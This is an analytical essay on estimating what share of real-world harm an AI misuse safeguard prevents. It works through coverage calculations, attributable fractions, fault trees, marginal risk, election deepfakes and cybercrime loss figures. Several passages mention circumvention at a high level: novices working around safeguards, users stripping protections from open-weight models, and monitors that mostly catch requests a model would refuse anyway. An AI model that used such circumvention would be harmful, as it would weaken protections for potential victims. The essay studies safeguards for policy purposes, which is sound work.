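# How much of a harm an AI safeguard actually covers, and how to estimate it

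## What does it mean for a safeguard to cover part of a harm?

An AI safeguard is a measure to stop people from using an AI system to do harm. Chatbot developers train their models to refuse some requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, ban accounts, and restrict some models to vetted customers. Outside the AI companies, firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for the genes of dangerous pathogens. Tests of these safeguards usually measure how often they work, such as the share of dangerous requests a filter catches. But someone deciding where to put money or effort needs to know how much of the harm in the world the safeguard prevents.

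The two figures can be very far apart. The "Cyber harm coverage" section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a general-purpose model, gives the share of harmful example requests that the model's filters flag. The filters "fully saturate" the test, meaning that they score about as high as it allows. That is a good result for the filters, but it doesn't measure how much cybercrime runs through Claude, how much of that crime would have happened without Claude, or where people go after a filter blocks them. If little cybercrime runs through Claude, most of that crime would have happened anyway, and blocked users switch to another model, then a filter can block nearly every dangerous request it sees while total losses stay about the same.

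### Pathways, channels and uplift

A harm pathway is the sequence of steps by which a harm comes about. In a ransomware attack, for example, a criminal group picks a company, gets into its network with a deceptive email or a stolen password, spreads to the machines that matter, uses malicious software to lock the files, and demands money to unlock them. An AI model might write the email or fix bugs in the malicious code. This help is a channel, the part of a pathway that a safeguard acts on. A filter on a chatbot doesn't affect the rest of the pathway, so the group can still buy the password or write the email itself.

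A deliberately caused epidemic has a different pathway, and much of it is physical work. Someone has to want to cause it, get a pathogen, grow it and release it. The channel here is a model's answers to questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one filter on this channel. Small classifiers look for requests in restricted areas of biology, and when one flags a request, the system sends it to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities. The user still gets help from an AI, so the filter removes only the difference between the help the two models can give, which could be large or small.

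Uplift is how much AI increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring it by dividing how well people do at a task with AI by how well they do with search engines and other ordinary tools. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with AI. If someone can do the task only with AI, the ratio is infinite, and the paper treats that case as an alarm.

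Uplift depends on what a model is compared with. Anthropic concludes in its system card that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over when the cyber filters fire. This does not mean that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift relative to using no AI.

Uplift also doesn't measure how many people attempt a harm. A model could make people ten times better at a crime that nobody attempts and add no harm. An estimate therefore needs a base rate, which is how often a harm occurs, or how large it is, before any effect of AI. It also needs a way to convert ability into damage, and the usual way is to calculate expected harm. This is the number of attempts multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the damage per success, typically over a year. AI could raise any of these three factors.

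Finally, a safeguard depends on the model's release condition, meaning the terms on which people can use it. A developer may keep a model for internal use, offer it to vetted users, open it to the public, or publish its weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) for anyone to download. Anthropic released the same model on two of these terms, to the public as Fable 5.1 with extra filters, and to vetted users as Mythos 5.1 with some of those filters relaxed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a developer cannot recall published weights, and that users can remove safeguards more easily from these open-weight models.

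### From total harm to harm prevented

With these terms, we can work from the total harm of some kind to the part a safeguard prevents. The total is everything victims lose in a year, whatever method is used against them.

The involvement share is the fraction of that total in which someone used AI, whether or not it made a difference. The attributable share is the fraction that would not have happened without AI. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to fix the grammar in a letter that would have fooled the victim anyway, the fraud counts toward the involvement share but not the attributable share.

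Reach is the fraction of AI-attributable harm that passes through systems to which the safeguard applies. Efficacy is the fraction of the harm within reach that the safeguard blocks. Displacement is the fraction of the blocked harm that happens anyway, because the person switches to an AI system the safeguard does not govern. Coverage is what remains at the end, as a fraction of total harm:

coverage = attributable share × reach × efficacy × (1 − displacement)

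This chain is a way to keep track of how much of a harm a safeguard covers. It is not a standard measure from the literature, and other people would divide the problem differently.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published work. It describes a developer whose chatbot could help novices cause large-scale harm through one pathway, where a novice is a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Expected harm in its model is the number of attempts times the damage times the chance of success, which grows with the time a novice puts in. The chatbot cuts the time needed. The safeguards add some back because the novice has to spend hours or days getting around them, and some novices will not put in the extra time. The developer estimates the delay by paying skilled testers to try to get around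 the safeguards. It then subtracts the harm expected with no chatbot from the harm expected with the safeguarded chatbot, and checks whether the difference is below a threshold it has set.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can set each one cautiously. The model assumes that the number of attempts per year is fixed and that a chatbot raises the risk only by saving time. They ask whether the harm a chatbot adds is small enough to accept, which is a little different from asking how much of the harm a safeguard covers. If a chatbot never added much harm, its developer could easily pass their test with a safeguard that prevents almost nothing.

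To illustrate the chain with invented numbers, suppose one kind of cybercrime costs its victims $100 million a year. Criminals used AI in the cases behind $39 million of this, and $13 million would not have been lost without AI. (Figures like these two are hard to estimate, but this example takes them as given.) Of the $13 million, 60%, or $7.8 million, involved AI systems that apply the safeguard. The safeguard blocks half of that, or $3.9 million, but half of the blocked crime happens anyway with the help of another model. The safeguard therefore prevents about $2 million of the original $100 million in losses, so its coverage is about 2%.

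The multiplication does not use the $39 million. The figure is worth including because people will often have it and not the $13 million, and will be tempted to use it. Doing so here would triple the answer.

Changing one factor at a time gives the following.

| Change to the example | Loss prevented per year |
|---|---|
| No change | $1.95 million |
| Reach rises from 60% to 90% | $2.9 million |
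| Efficacy rises from 50% to 100% | $3.9 million |
| Displacement falls from 50% to zero | $3.9 million |
| Attributable share rises from 13% to 39% | $5.85 million |

Even a perfect filter would only double the result. The attributable share matters most, because it is the smallest factor and because it sets a ceiling. No safeguard on the AI channel can prevent more than $13 million of the $100 million. The share is also likely to be the hardest factor to estimate. If it could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, coverage could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3%. If efficacy could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, coverage ranges only from about 1.6% to 2.3%. An expensive test that measures a filter's efficacy precisely may therefore hardly narrow the estimate of how much harm the filter prevents.

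The ceiling does not apply to measures that act elsewhere on the pathway. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, mentions hardening critical infrastructure against attack as an alternative to safeguards on the model. In the example, better defences that cut all losses by 3% would do more than the filter, and nobody would need to know which criminals had used AI. The institute also notes that the non-AI parts of a pathway may get easier over time. If they do, the attributable share can change even if the model and its filters stay the same.

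### Why the factors are hard to measure apart

Reach and efficacy can be measured separately and then multiplied, as in the formula, only if the people a safeguard stops are typical of the people who do the damage, and there is good reason to doubt that they are.

Suppose 100 criminals cause the $7.8 million of harm within reach. Ninety are amateurs who together cause $0.8 million, and ten are professionals who cause the other $7 million. A filter that stops every amateur and no professional stops 90% of the criminals but only about 10% of the harm. Efficacy in the chain means the share of harm stopped. Developers' tests are closer to measuring the share of criminals stopped, but they count requests, which is even further from measuring damage. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that filters catch requests the model would refuse anyway 1.1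 to 6.4 times as often as requests it would answer, so a raw block rate overstates the protection a filter adds.

Skilled people are probably also harder to catch. Anthropic writes that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous biological work look like ordinary research, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states likely maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes. The safety case from Clymer and colleagues deals only with novices.

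But the bias does not have to run that way. Professionals could do much of their damage without AI, and the $7.8 million excludes any harm they would have done anyway. If AI mainly lets amateurs do things they couldn't do before, then amateurs cause most of the attributable harm, and a filter that stops only them prevents most of the harm a filter could prevent. Whether amateurs or professionals cause most of the attributable harm may well differ between fraud and pathogens. Finding out requires evidence about who causes the harm, which a filter's block rate does not provide.

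Reach and displacement also depend on each other. If every AI system applied the safeguard, reach would be 100% and displacement would be zero, because there would be no ungoverned model to switch to. In the example, the filter would then prevent $6.5 million in harm while still missing half of what it screens. Open-weight models are the main reason not to expect anything close to this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* explains that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, can guard its own hosted service, but that those protections are gone once someone runs the weights on their own hardware. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it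 unclear how their counterfactual risk, meaning the harm they add, will compare with that of closed models.

### Frequent harms and rare ones

The worked example assumed a harm that happens all the time, as fraud does. Police reports, insurance claims and surveys record some of the victims, so an estimator has a total to start from, though it may be a poor one. Bengio and colleagues describe the criminal use of AI-generated content as well documented, but add that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. Still, more data would help, and facts might contradict an estimate that is badly wrong.

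Deliberately caused epidemics, by contrast, are rare but could be vast. In nearly every year the measurable harm is zero, so an estimator has to work with expected harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance each year of an epidemic that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, and a safeguard with 2% coverage is worth $200 million a year, a hundred times what the same percentage was worth in the cybercrime example. That benefit would be very hard to observe. At a 1% annual risk, the chance of twenty years without an epidemic is about 82%. A far better safeguard that halved the risk would raise that chance only to about 90%, so twenty years without an epidemic would be almost no evidence about whether the safeguard worked.

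So for rare harms, estimates of nearly every factor in the chain have to rely on indirect evidence, such as experiments on parts of the pathway, models of how the parts fit together, and expert judgement. Each of these can be wrong for a long time before an event exposes the error. The base rate is also disputed, because there are only a handful of past cases to estimate it from.

Most of the cyber harm that victims report is ordinary extortion and theft, but a single attack on a power grid or a widely used piece of software could cost more than years of ordinary crime. A count of last year's losses will mostly miss that possibility. The same filter can also cover quite different shares of the two kinds of harm, because the people capable of attacking a power grid are unlikely to be the people who send fraudulent emails, and they may need a model's help with different tasks or not need it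 at all.

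## How can a share of harm be assigned to one channel?

Epidemiologists usually measure how much of a disease comes from one cause with the population attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not have occurred if nobody had been exposed to that cause. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) traces the best-known formula for it to Morton Levin, who wanted to know how much lung cancer was due to smoking. The same formula estimates the share of harm due to AI if we replace smokers with attackers who use AI, and cases of cancer with units of harm.

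### The attributable fraction

Let p be the share of attackers who use AI. Let RR, short for relative risk, be the harm caused per AI user divided by the harm caused per non-user. Then:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

If attackers who don't use AI cause 1 unit of harm on average, AI users cause RR units, and the average over all attackers is 1 + p(RR − 1). If AI disappeared and all attackers caused 1 unit on average, that average would fall by p(RR − 1). The formula is this fall divided by the original average.

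Suppose 30% of attackers use AI and RR is 1.5. Out of 100 attackers, the 30 AI users cause 45 units of harm and the other 70 cause 70 units. AI users therefore cause 45 of the 115 units, or 39%. But they would have caused 30 units without AI, so only 15 of the 115 units, or 13%, are attributable to it. (The $39 million and $13 million in the earlier cybercrime example use these percentages.)

Multiplying the involvement share, 39%, by (RR − 1)/RR, which is one third here, also gives the 13%. Ferguson and colleagues credit this method to the epidemiologist Miettinen. If AI doubled the harm each user caused, half of the involvement share would be attributable to AI, and if it multiplied the harm by ten, 90% would be. So the involvement share is close to the attributable share only when AI makes its users many times more harmful.

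Miettinen's version is probably more useful for AI misuse. Nobody has a list of all attackers, so p is nearly impossible to know, but investigators sometimes learn whether the people behind a particular attack used AI. Epidemiologists can usually find out how many people in a country smoke more easily than how many of its cancer patients do, so they often use Levin's version instead.

Both versions need RR, which is hard to measure. The uplift ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose resembles RR but compares how well people do at a task, rather than how much harm they cause. For example, someone who writes fraudulent emails five times as fast won't necessarily steal five times as much.

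### When AI users differ from other attackers

The calculation assumes that AI users would cause as much harm without AI as non-users do. This may well be false, because a gang with money and technical staff can adopt new tools early, and it was already doing more damage than most gangs.

Suppose skilled attackers each cause 2 units of harm without AI, and ordinary attackers each cause 1. Using AI raises the harm any attacker causes by 20%. Half of the attackers who use AI are skilled, compared with only a fifth of those who don't.

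| | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 15 | 14 |
| Ordinary attackers | 15 | 56 |
| Harm they would cause without AI | 45 | 84 |
| Harm they actually cause | 54 | 84 |
| Actual harm per attacker | 1.8 | 1.2 |

An analyst who sees only the last row will calculate an RR of 1.5 and conclude, as before, that 13% of the harm is attributable to AI. The true figure is 9 units out of 138, or 6.5%. If 24 of the 30 AI users were skilled and AI had no effect, the last row would look the same and the analyst would still get 13%, although the true figure would be zero.

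The formula can also underestimate AI's share of the harm. Suppose weak attackers adopt AI first, and it doubles the harm they cause, so that each now causes as much as an attacker without AI. RR is then 1 and the formula gives zero, although 15% of the harm would disappear without AI.

The remedy is to compare attackers of similar skill, which gives the correct ratio of 1.2 in the table. Putting 1.2 into Levin's formula gives 5.7%, which is a little too low, because the formula assumes that AI users are no more skilled than attackers in general. Multiplying the involvement share by (1.2 − 1)/1.2 gives the right answer, 6.5%. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, a paper on shift work, lists putting an adjusted ratio into Levin's formula as a pitfall in its own field. Ferguson and colleagues demonstrate the error with an invented population in which high blood pressure is more common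 among inactive people. The true fraction there is 20%, and Levin's formula gives 18.4%. These errors are small compared with the error from not adjusting at all. Measuring attackers' skill is a greater difficulty, because most attackers are anonymous.

The ratio also has to describe the attackers who use AI. If AI helps amateurs a lot but most of the attackers who use it are professionals, a ratio averaged over all attackers will be too high.

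Even a perfect comparison of AI users with non-users leaves out two things. Some AI users might never have attacked anyone without AI. If this is true of 10 of the 30 AI users in the first example, the attributable share rises from 13% to 22%. But criminals may also compete for victims. If AI users rob people whom non-users would otherwise have robbed, removing AI prevents less harm than the formula implies.

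The population attributable fraction is the share of harm that would disappear if the extra risk vanished and nothing else changed. Levine (2006) argues in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* that this is of little use unless someone can name an intervention that would do it. In her example, obesity could be reduced by persuading people to eat better and exercise, or by widespread liposuction. These would have very different effects on mortality, and the attributable fraction for obesity need not match either. With AI, no available measure takes every model away from every criminal, so an actual filter will prevent less than the 13%.

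Levine also points out that a broad definition of exposure can produce a large fraction that explains nothing. If being over 15 counts as a risk factor for breast cancer, nearly all breast cancer is attributable to it. Similarly, "used AI" could mean that a model wrote the malicious code, or only that someone translated an email with it. Two surveys of the same crimes could report very different shares because their definitions of AI use differ.

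### Fault trees and shares that add up to more than 100%

The attributable fraction treats an attack as a single event. Engineers who study accidents usually break the event into steps with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works down to its possible causes. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes the two basic ways to connect those causes. Under an AND gate, every input has to happen, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities if the inputs are independent. Under an OR gate, one input is enough, so for two inputs the analyst adds their probabilities and subtracts the chance that both happen.

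In a simple ransomware attack, the attacker has to get into a network AND lock the files. To get in, the attacker can use an AI-written email OR a stolen password. Suppose the email works 20% of the time and the password 25%, independently of each other. The chance of getting in is 20% + 25% − 5%, or 40%, where the 5% is the chance that both work and would otherwise be counted twice. If an attacker who gets in manages to lock the files half the time, the attack succeeds 20% of the time.

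Engineers use importance measures to estimate how much each cause contributes to a result. Two of these measures give different results for how much of that 20% is due to the AI-written email.

The email's Fussell-Vesely importance is the probability that the attacker succeeds through any combination of steps that includes the email, divided by the total probability that the attacker succeeds. The email works and the attacker locks the files 10% of the time, and the attacker succeeds 20% of the time overall, so the email's importance is 10/20, or 50%.

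Risk reduction worth is how far the risk falls if the email never works. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined it in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to find the improvements that would reduce risk most. With only the password left, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time instead of 20%. Analysts may report this as a difference of 7.5 percentage points or a ratio of 1.6. As a share of the original risk, the reduction is 37.5%.

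The 50% is larger because it includes attacks in which the password would have worked anyway. It is like the involvement share, and the 37.5% is like the attributable share. *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2024) recommends using the 37.5% type of figure to set priorities. When every probability is small, the two figures nearly agree, because two routes rarely succeed at once. Sources do not use the names consistently. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* describes Fussell-Vesely importance as the reduction in risk when an event's probability goes to zero, so readers need to check which calculation an analyst did.

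The two steps under the AND gate are getting in and locking the files. The attack fails if either is prevented, so each step accounts for 100% of the risk. Together they account for 200% because both shares count the same attacks in full.

The shares of a real disease attributed to different causes can also add up to more than 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* quotes a global study that attributed 39.1% of deaths from oesophageal cancer to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass index and 7.3% to chewing tobacco. These total 115.8%, before counting any other cause. The paper's method brings the total to 100% by giving separate shares to combinations of causes. Smoking alone then gets 16.3%, but that no longer estimates how many deaths would be avoided if nobody smoked, which is the kind of estimate we need for a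 safeguard.

Shares of a harm can therefore add up to more than 100%. If AI accounts for 60% of some harm, better passwords might also prevent 60% of it, or 90%, so a large share for AI is not a reason to avoid working on other steps that lead to the harm.

When channels are alternatives to each other, their shares can add up to less than 100%. In the ransomware example, stopping the email cuts the risk by 37.5% and stopping the stolen password cuts it by 50%, for a total of 87.5%. Yet stopping both cuts it by 100%, because there is no other way in. If each method worked every time, stopping only one would not reduce the risk, so an analyst who assessed them separately would give each a share of zero. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, similarly warned in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) that parts of a plant that are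 unimportant individually may be important as a group.

A practical advantage of fault trees is that rough data are enough to find the steps that matter when some steps matter far more than others. NASA reports that in many past analyses fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the risk, and that the importance of different events often varied by orders of magnitude. Cyber risk models that follow an attack stage by stage use a similar breakdown.

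Importance measures change one probability and hold the others constant. This is reasonable for a valve, because fixing one fault doesn't make its other faults more likely. But an attacker whose emails stop working will probably put more effort into stealing passwords, so the 37.5% is best read as a maximum. A tree can also leave out a route that nobody thought of. NASA warns that calculated probabilities as low as one in a billion are "fictitious" and generally show that the analyst has missed the more likely ways for the event to happen. The same concern applies to a tiny calculated probability of a biological attack.

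### Marginal risk

Most arguments about AI misuse use neither formulas nor fault trees. They are about marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a procedure for assessing it. They had in mind general-purpose open-weight models, which they call open foundation models, but most of the procedure would work for any model. It has six steps:

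1. Identify the threat. Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is, since a lone hacker and a government have different resources.
2. Describe the existing risk, without open models. Criminals were sending fraudulent emails long before they had language models.
3. Describe the existing defences. Spam filters, for instance, catch many fraudulent emails whoever or whatever wrote them.
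4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning harm that open models add after allowing for steps 2 and 3.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk, by improving old defences or building new ones, perhaps with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

Steps 2 and 4 roughly correspond to the attributable fraction. Unlike the fraction, Step 5 accounts for defenders also changing what they do.

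Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searching for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. That was in February 2024, and models have become far better at finding flaws since then. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual imagery of real people made without their consent, and thought it hard to defend against. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open models let non-experts produce them of specific people, some of the models ran on a phone, and there were already victims.

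They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to bioweapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models increase the risk. This explains some of the disagreement about biological risks at the time. One side pointed out that a model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and the other that the information was already online. Both were right, but showing what the model added required comparing it with what was already online.

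The procedure doesn't produce a number, and its authors say it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits. It also can't account for kinds of misuse nobody has thought of.

The more serious objections are to marginal risk itself, and one is that the answer depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The same model can look dangerous or harmless depending on which baseline is used, and the paper finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one applies. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google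 DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate that they consider risk relative to competitors' models. A company that does this might weaken its own safeguards because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones.

The other objection is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose each of ten successive models raises expected harm by 5% over the one before. A rule that allows increases of up to 10% would pass all ten, and by the end expected harm would be 63% higher. GovAI calls this the "boiling frog" effect. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and calls the whole idea of marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems.

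If an equally capable model is free to download, a company that withholds its own may prevent very little misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, says that a fixed historical baseline gives consistency and clear benchmarks but could handicap development, depending on what other developers do. GovAI replies that matching a rival's weaker safeguards leaves total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. For example, accidents such as bad health advice probably increase with the number of users.

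Suppose ten companies offer equally helpful models and criminals can switch freely between them. Removing any one model would prevent no harm, so each company can truthfully report that its marginal risk relative to its competitors is zero. Yet removing all ten would prevent all the harm attributable to AI. Marginal risk may be the right figure for one company's decision when the others won't change theirs, but it is the wrong figure for a government that can set rules for all of them.

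Coverage estimates need to measure the attributable share against a world without AI, because displacement already accounts for people who switch to other models. Measuring the harm a model adds beyond its best rival and then subtracting displacement counts that switching twice. However, the no-AI baseline is getting harder to observe now that ordinary search engines answer questions with AI.

### Judging case by case

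When cases are few and well documented, an analyst can skip the ratios and ask what would have happened in each case without AI. Sayash Kapoor, the marginal-risk paper's lead author, and Arvind Narayanan did something close to this in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024). Many people had feared that AI-generated fakes would disrupt that year's elections. Kapoor and Narayanan went through all 78 entries in WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI to make political content in elections around the world.

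They first coded whether each entry was meant to deceive. Making a candidate appear to say something they hadn't said counted as deceptive, while parody, unintended chatbot errors and openly translated speeches did not. Half of the 78 entries (39) were not deceptive. Of the 22 uses for campaigning, 19 seemed intended only to improve the campaign's materials.

For the 39 deceptive entries, they then estimated what similar content would have cost to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. Each estimate was a few hundred dollars at most. One video in the database turned out to involve a hired actor and no AI.

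In the best-known case, a phone call used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. It was a fixed recording, so Kapoor and Narayanan think an impersonator could have made it about as easily. Donald Trump shared AI images of Taylor Swift fans in "Swifties for Trump" shirts, but anyone could have edited real photographs or handed out shirts at a rally, and two of the images he shared were real. An Indian video editor deceived voters without AI by cutting the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

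Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a count of known misinformation about the 2024 US election, in which such "cheap fakes" appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content. If that count is right, AI was involved in about one in eight of the fakes, so a perfect safeguard on AI could have prevented only about an eighth of them, even if none of the AI fakes would have existed otherwise. This is a useful upper bound that requires no estimate of RR, but it applies to the number of fakes, not the harm they did.

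The cost estimates are good evidence that people *could* have made these fakes without AI, but weaker evidence that they *would* have. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the man who made the Biden audio, a street magician, said it took him 20 minutes and $1. A political consultant who is prepared to break the law will probably pay a few hundred dollars to make one without AI, but a bored teenager or someone who wants a thousand different recordings might not. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that cost was never the main obstacle. In their view, false stories spread mostly among people who already want to believe them, and AI doesn't make them cheaper to distribute. This seems right for a single video aimed at a whole country, but it is less convincing for personal messages to individual voters, which each need their own content.

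The method also depends on who collected the cases. A fake that nobody detected isn't in the database, and the most convincing fakes are presumably the hardest to detect. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that entries may be missing, but note that a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which started collecting earlier, had only 133 entries. Their coding gives every entry the same weight, so a fake that ten people saw counts as much as one that millions saw. The count also leaves out harm that involves no deepfake, such as when a politician dismisses a genuine recording as AI-generated, a danger Kapoor and Narayanan mention.

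The analysis excluded four entries that used fake videos of politicians in financial scams, because a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing. That is a good reason not to apply its conclusion to fraud, where quality and volume may both matter more.

The database also covers only 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that better technology would not change their conclusion. By April 2026, The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* described a much larger flow. Their argument that extra supply competes for the same audience could still hold, but their cost estimates came from 78 entries collected when such fakes were much rarer. Someone would have to classify the newer deepfakes to find out whether nearly all of them still have cheap substitutes.

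## How much cybercrime is there, and how much of it involves AI?

Coverage is a fraction of total harm, so estimating it requires an estimate of the total. Published estimates of the global cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for GovAI, reviews 27 estimates and then gives its own of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

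Lukosiute and colleagues count attacks on computers and data, such as ransomware, as well as ordinary crimes committed online, which are mostly fraud. Discussions of AI and cybercrime tend to be about hacking, but the researchers include fraud because police forces already see criminals using AI for it, and because much of the personal data that hackers steal is useful to fraudsters.

### Where the $500 billion comes from

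Businesses and public bodies bear about $200 billion of the total cost of cybercrime. That estimate starts from a 2025 UK government survey of 2,180 randomly chosen businesses. Of these, 43% had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of that group had suffered a bad outcome, such as stolen money or lost files. For businesses with a bad outcome, the worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Multiplying these figures and converting to dollars gives about $726 per business, including the majority that lost nothing.

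Lukosiute and colleagues extend this figure to the whole world by multiplying it by 3 to allow for other incidents in the same year, by the 1.4 million UK businesses with employees, by 1.8 to add the public sector, and by 32 because the world economy is roughly 32 times the size of the UK's. The product is about $176 billion, which they report as $200 billion.

Lukosiute and colleagues say the 3 is a guess. Businesses that noticed any attacks had about 20 a year on average. If only the worst one cost anything, the total would be about $60 billion, and if all 20 cost as much as the worst, it would be nearly $1.2 trillion. They chose a number near the low end because they think a few bad incidents cause most of the damage, which seems reasonable. The survey may also miss some of the largest losses. Its cost data include fewer than 80 businesses with 250 or more employees, and a single company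 with 100,000 employees could change the average a lot.

Individuals lose another $200 billion, an estimate from an academic survey of about 10,000 American adults in the summer of 2020, which asked about six kinds of crime, including card fraud, extortion and goods that never arrived. The last $100 billion is spending on defence. Market research firms put worldwide cybersecurity spending at roughly $200 billion a year, but Lukosiute and colleagues count only half of it because they assume the other half goes on cleaning up after attacks, which the business figure already includes.

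It makes sense to leave defence spending out of a coverage estimate. Stopping some attacks doesn't recover money already spent on protection, and companies would probably keep buying it even if attacks became somewhat rarer. The losses a safeguard could prevent are therefore closer to $400 billion a year.

The baseline also doesn't quite measure harm before AI had any effect, because the business survey is from 2025, when some attackers were already using AI. The survey of individuals took place more than two years before ChatGPT came out. If AI's share of the harm was small in 2025, the business survey's date hardly matters.

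The $500 billion leaves out what Lukosiute and colleagues call indirect costs. These include revenue that a company loses while its systems are down, the value of stolen designs and trade secrets, damage to reputations, and deaths or worse care when an attack disrupts a hospital. The figure also leaves out harm to national security. Estimates of these costs depend heavily on judgement. For example, a company that discovers a theft of trade secrets may not know for years what the thieves took or whether a competitor used it. The baseline therefore covers fraud fairly well but espionage badly, so a safeguard that mainly stopped spies would look less valuable than it is.

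### Why some totals run to trillions

Security companies have a commercial reason to publish high estimates of cybercrime's cost, since alarming figures help promote their products. Lukosiute and colleagues list the security company eSentire's estimate of $9.5 trillion for 2024 among those with no published method.

Other large totals have a method but don't measure actual losses. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published three models in 2018 that gave total costs of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The two lower figures estimate what attackers could destroy or steal if they succeeded against everything exposed to them, regardless of how likely an attack is. For the $10.1 trillion, RAND treated all of a company's assets as exposed, including, in its own example, a cornfield. For the $22.5 trillion, it took the share of revenue lost in a database of about 900 incidents,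 each serious enough for someone to record, and applied that share to whole industries as if every company had suffered such an incident. The result is about 22% of the world economy. RAND wasn't trying to measure actual losses, so the people who quote its figures that way are mostly at fault.

Adjusting police data gives a total much closer to the GovAI baseline. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. Assuming losses in other countries are proportional to the size of their economies, the world total is $631 billion if victims report 10% of losses and $70 billion if they report 90%. The reporting rate is probably nearer the low end, since a former head of the FBI's complaint centre estimated that 10% to 12% of victims report. But the share of losses reported could be higher than that, because people who lose more money may be more likely to report it.

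This evidence supports a total in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That figure is far too rough to reveal AI's effect, but good enough to estimate the value of a given coverage. A safeguard that covered 2% of cybercrime would prevent $2 billion of harm a year at the bottom of the GovAI interval and $20 billion at the top.

### What victims tell the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $20.877 billion in losses for 2025 and, for the first time, counted complaints that involved AI. According to PPC Land, a digital marketing trade publication, 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints involved AI, and the victims reported losing $893 million. That is 2.2% of the complaints and 4.3% of the losses.

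AI's share of the money lost is higher than its share of complaints, mainly because of investment fraud, in which people put their savings into a scheme that doesn't exist. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of AI-related losses, with an average loss of about $145,000 per complaint. The remaining AI-related complaints average about $14,500.

| Type of crime | Total reported loss | Loss where the victim mentioned AI | Share |
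|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Personal data breach | $1.3 billion | $19 million | 1.4% |
| Confidence and romance scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.6% |
| All complaints | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

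IC3 counts a complaint as AI-related only if the person who filed it mentions AI. A victim may well notice AI in a badly made video of a celebrity recommending an investment. But in business email compromise, where a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier and asks an employee to send money, the victim sees an ordinary email. Chatbots are very good at writing these emails, and nobody can tell from a competent one whether a person or a model wrote it. So the 1% in the table probably reflects how often victims recognize AI and understates how often these fraudsters use it.

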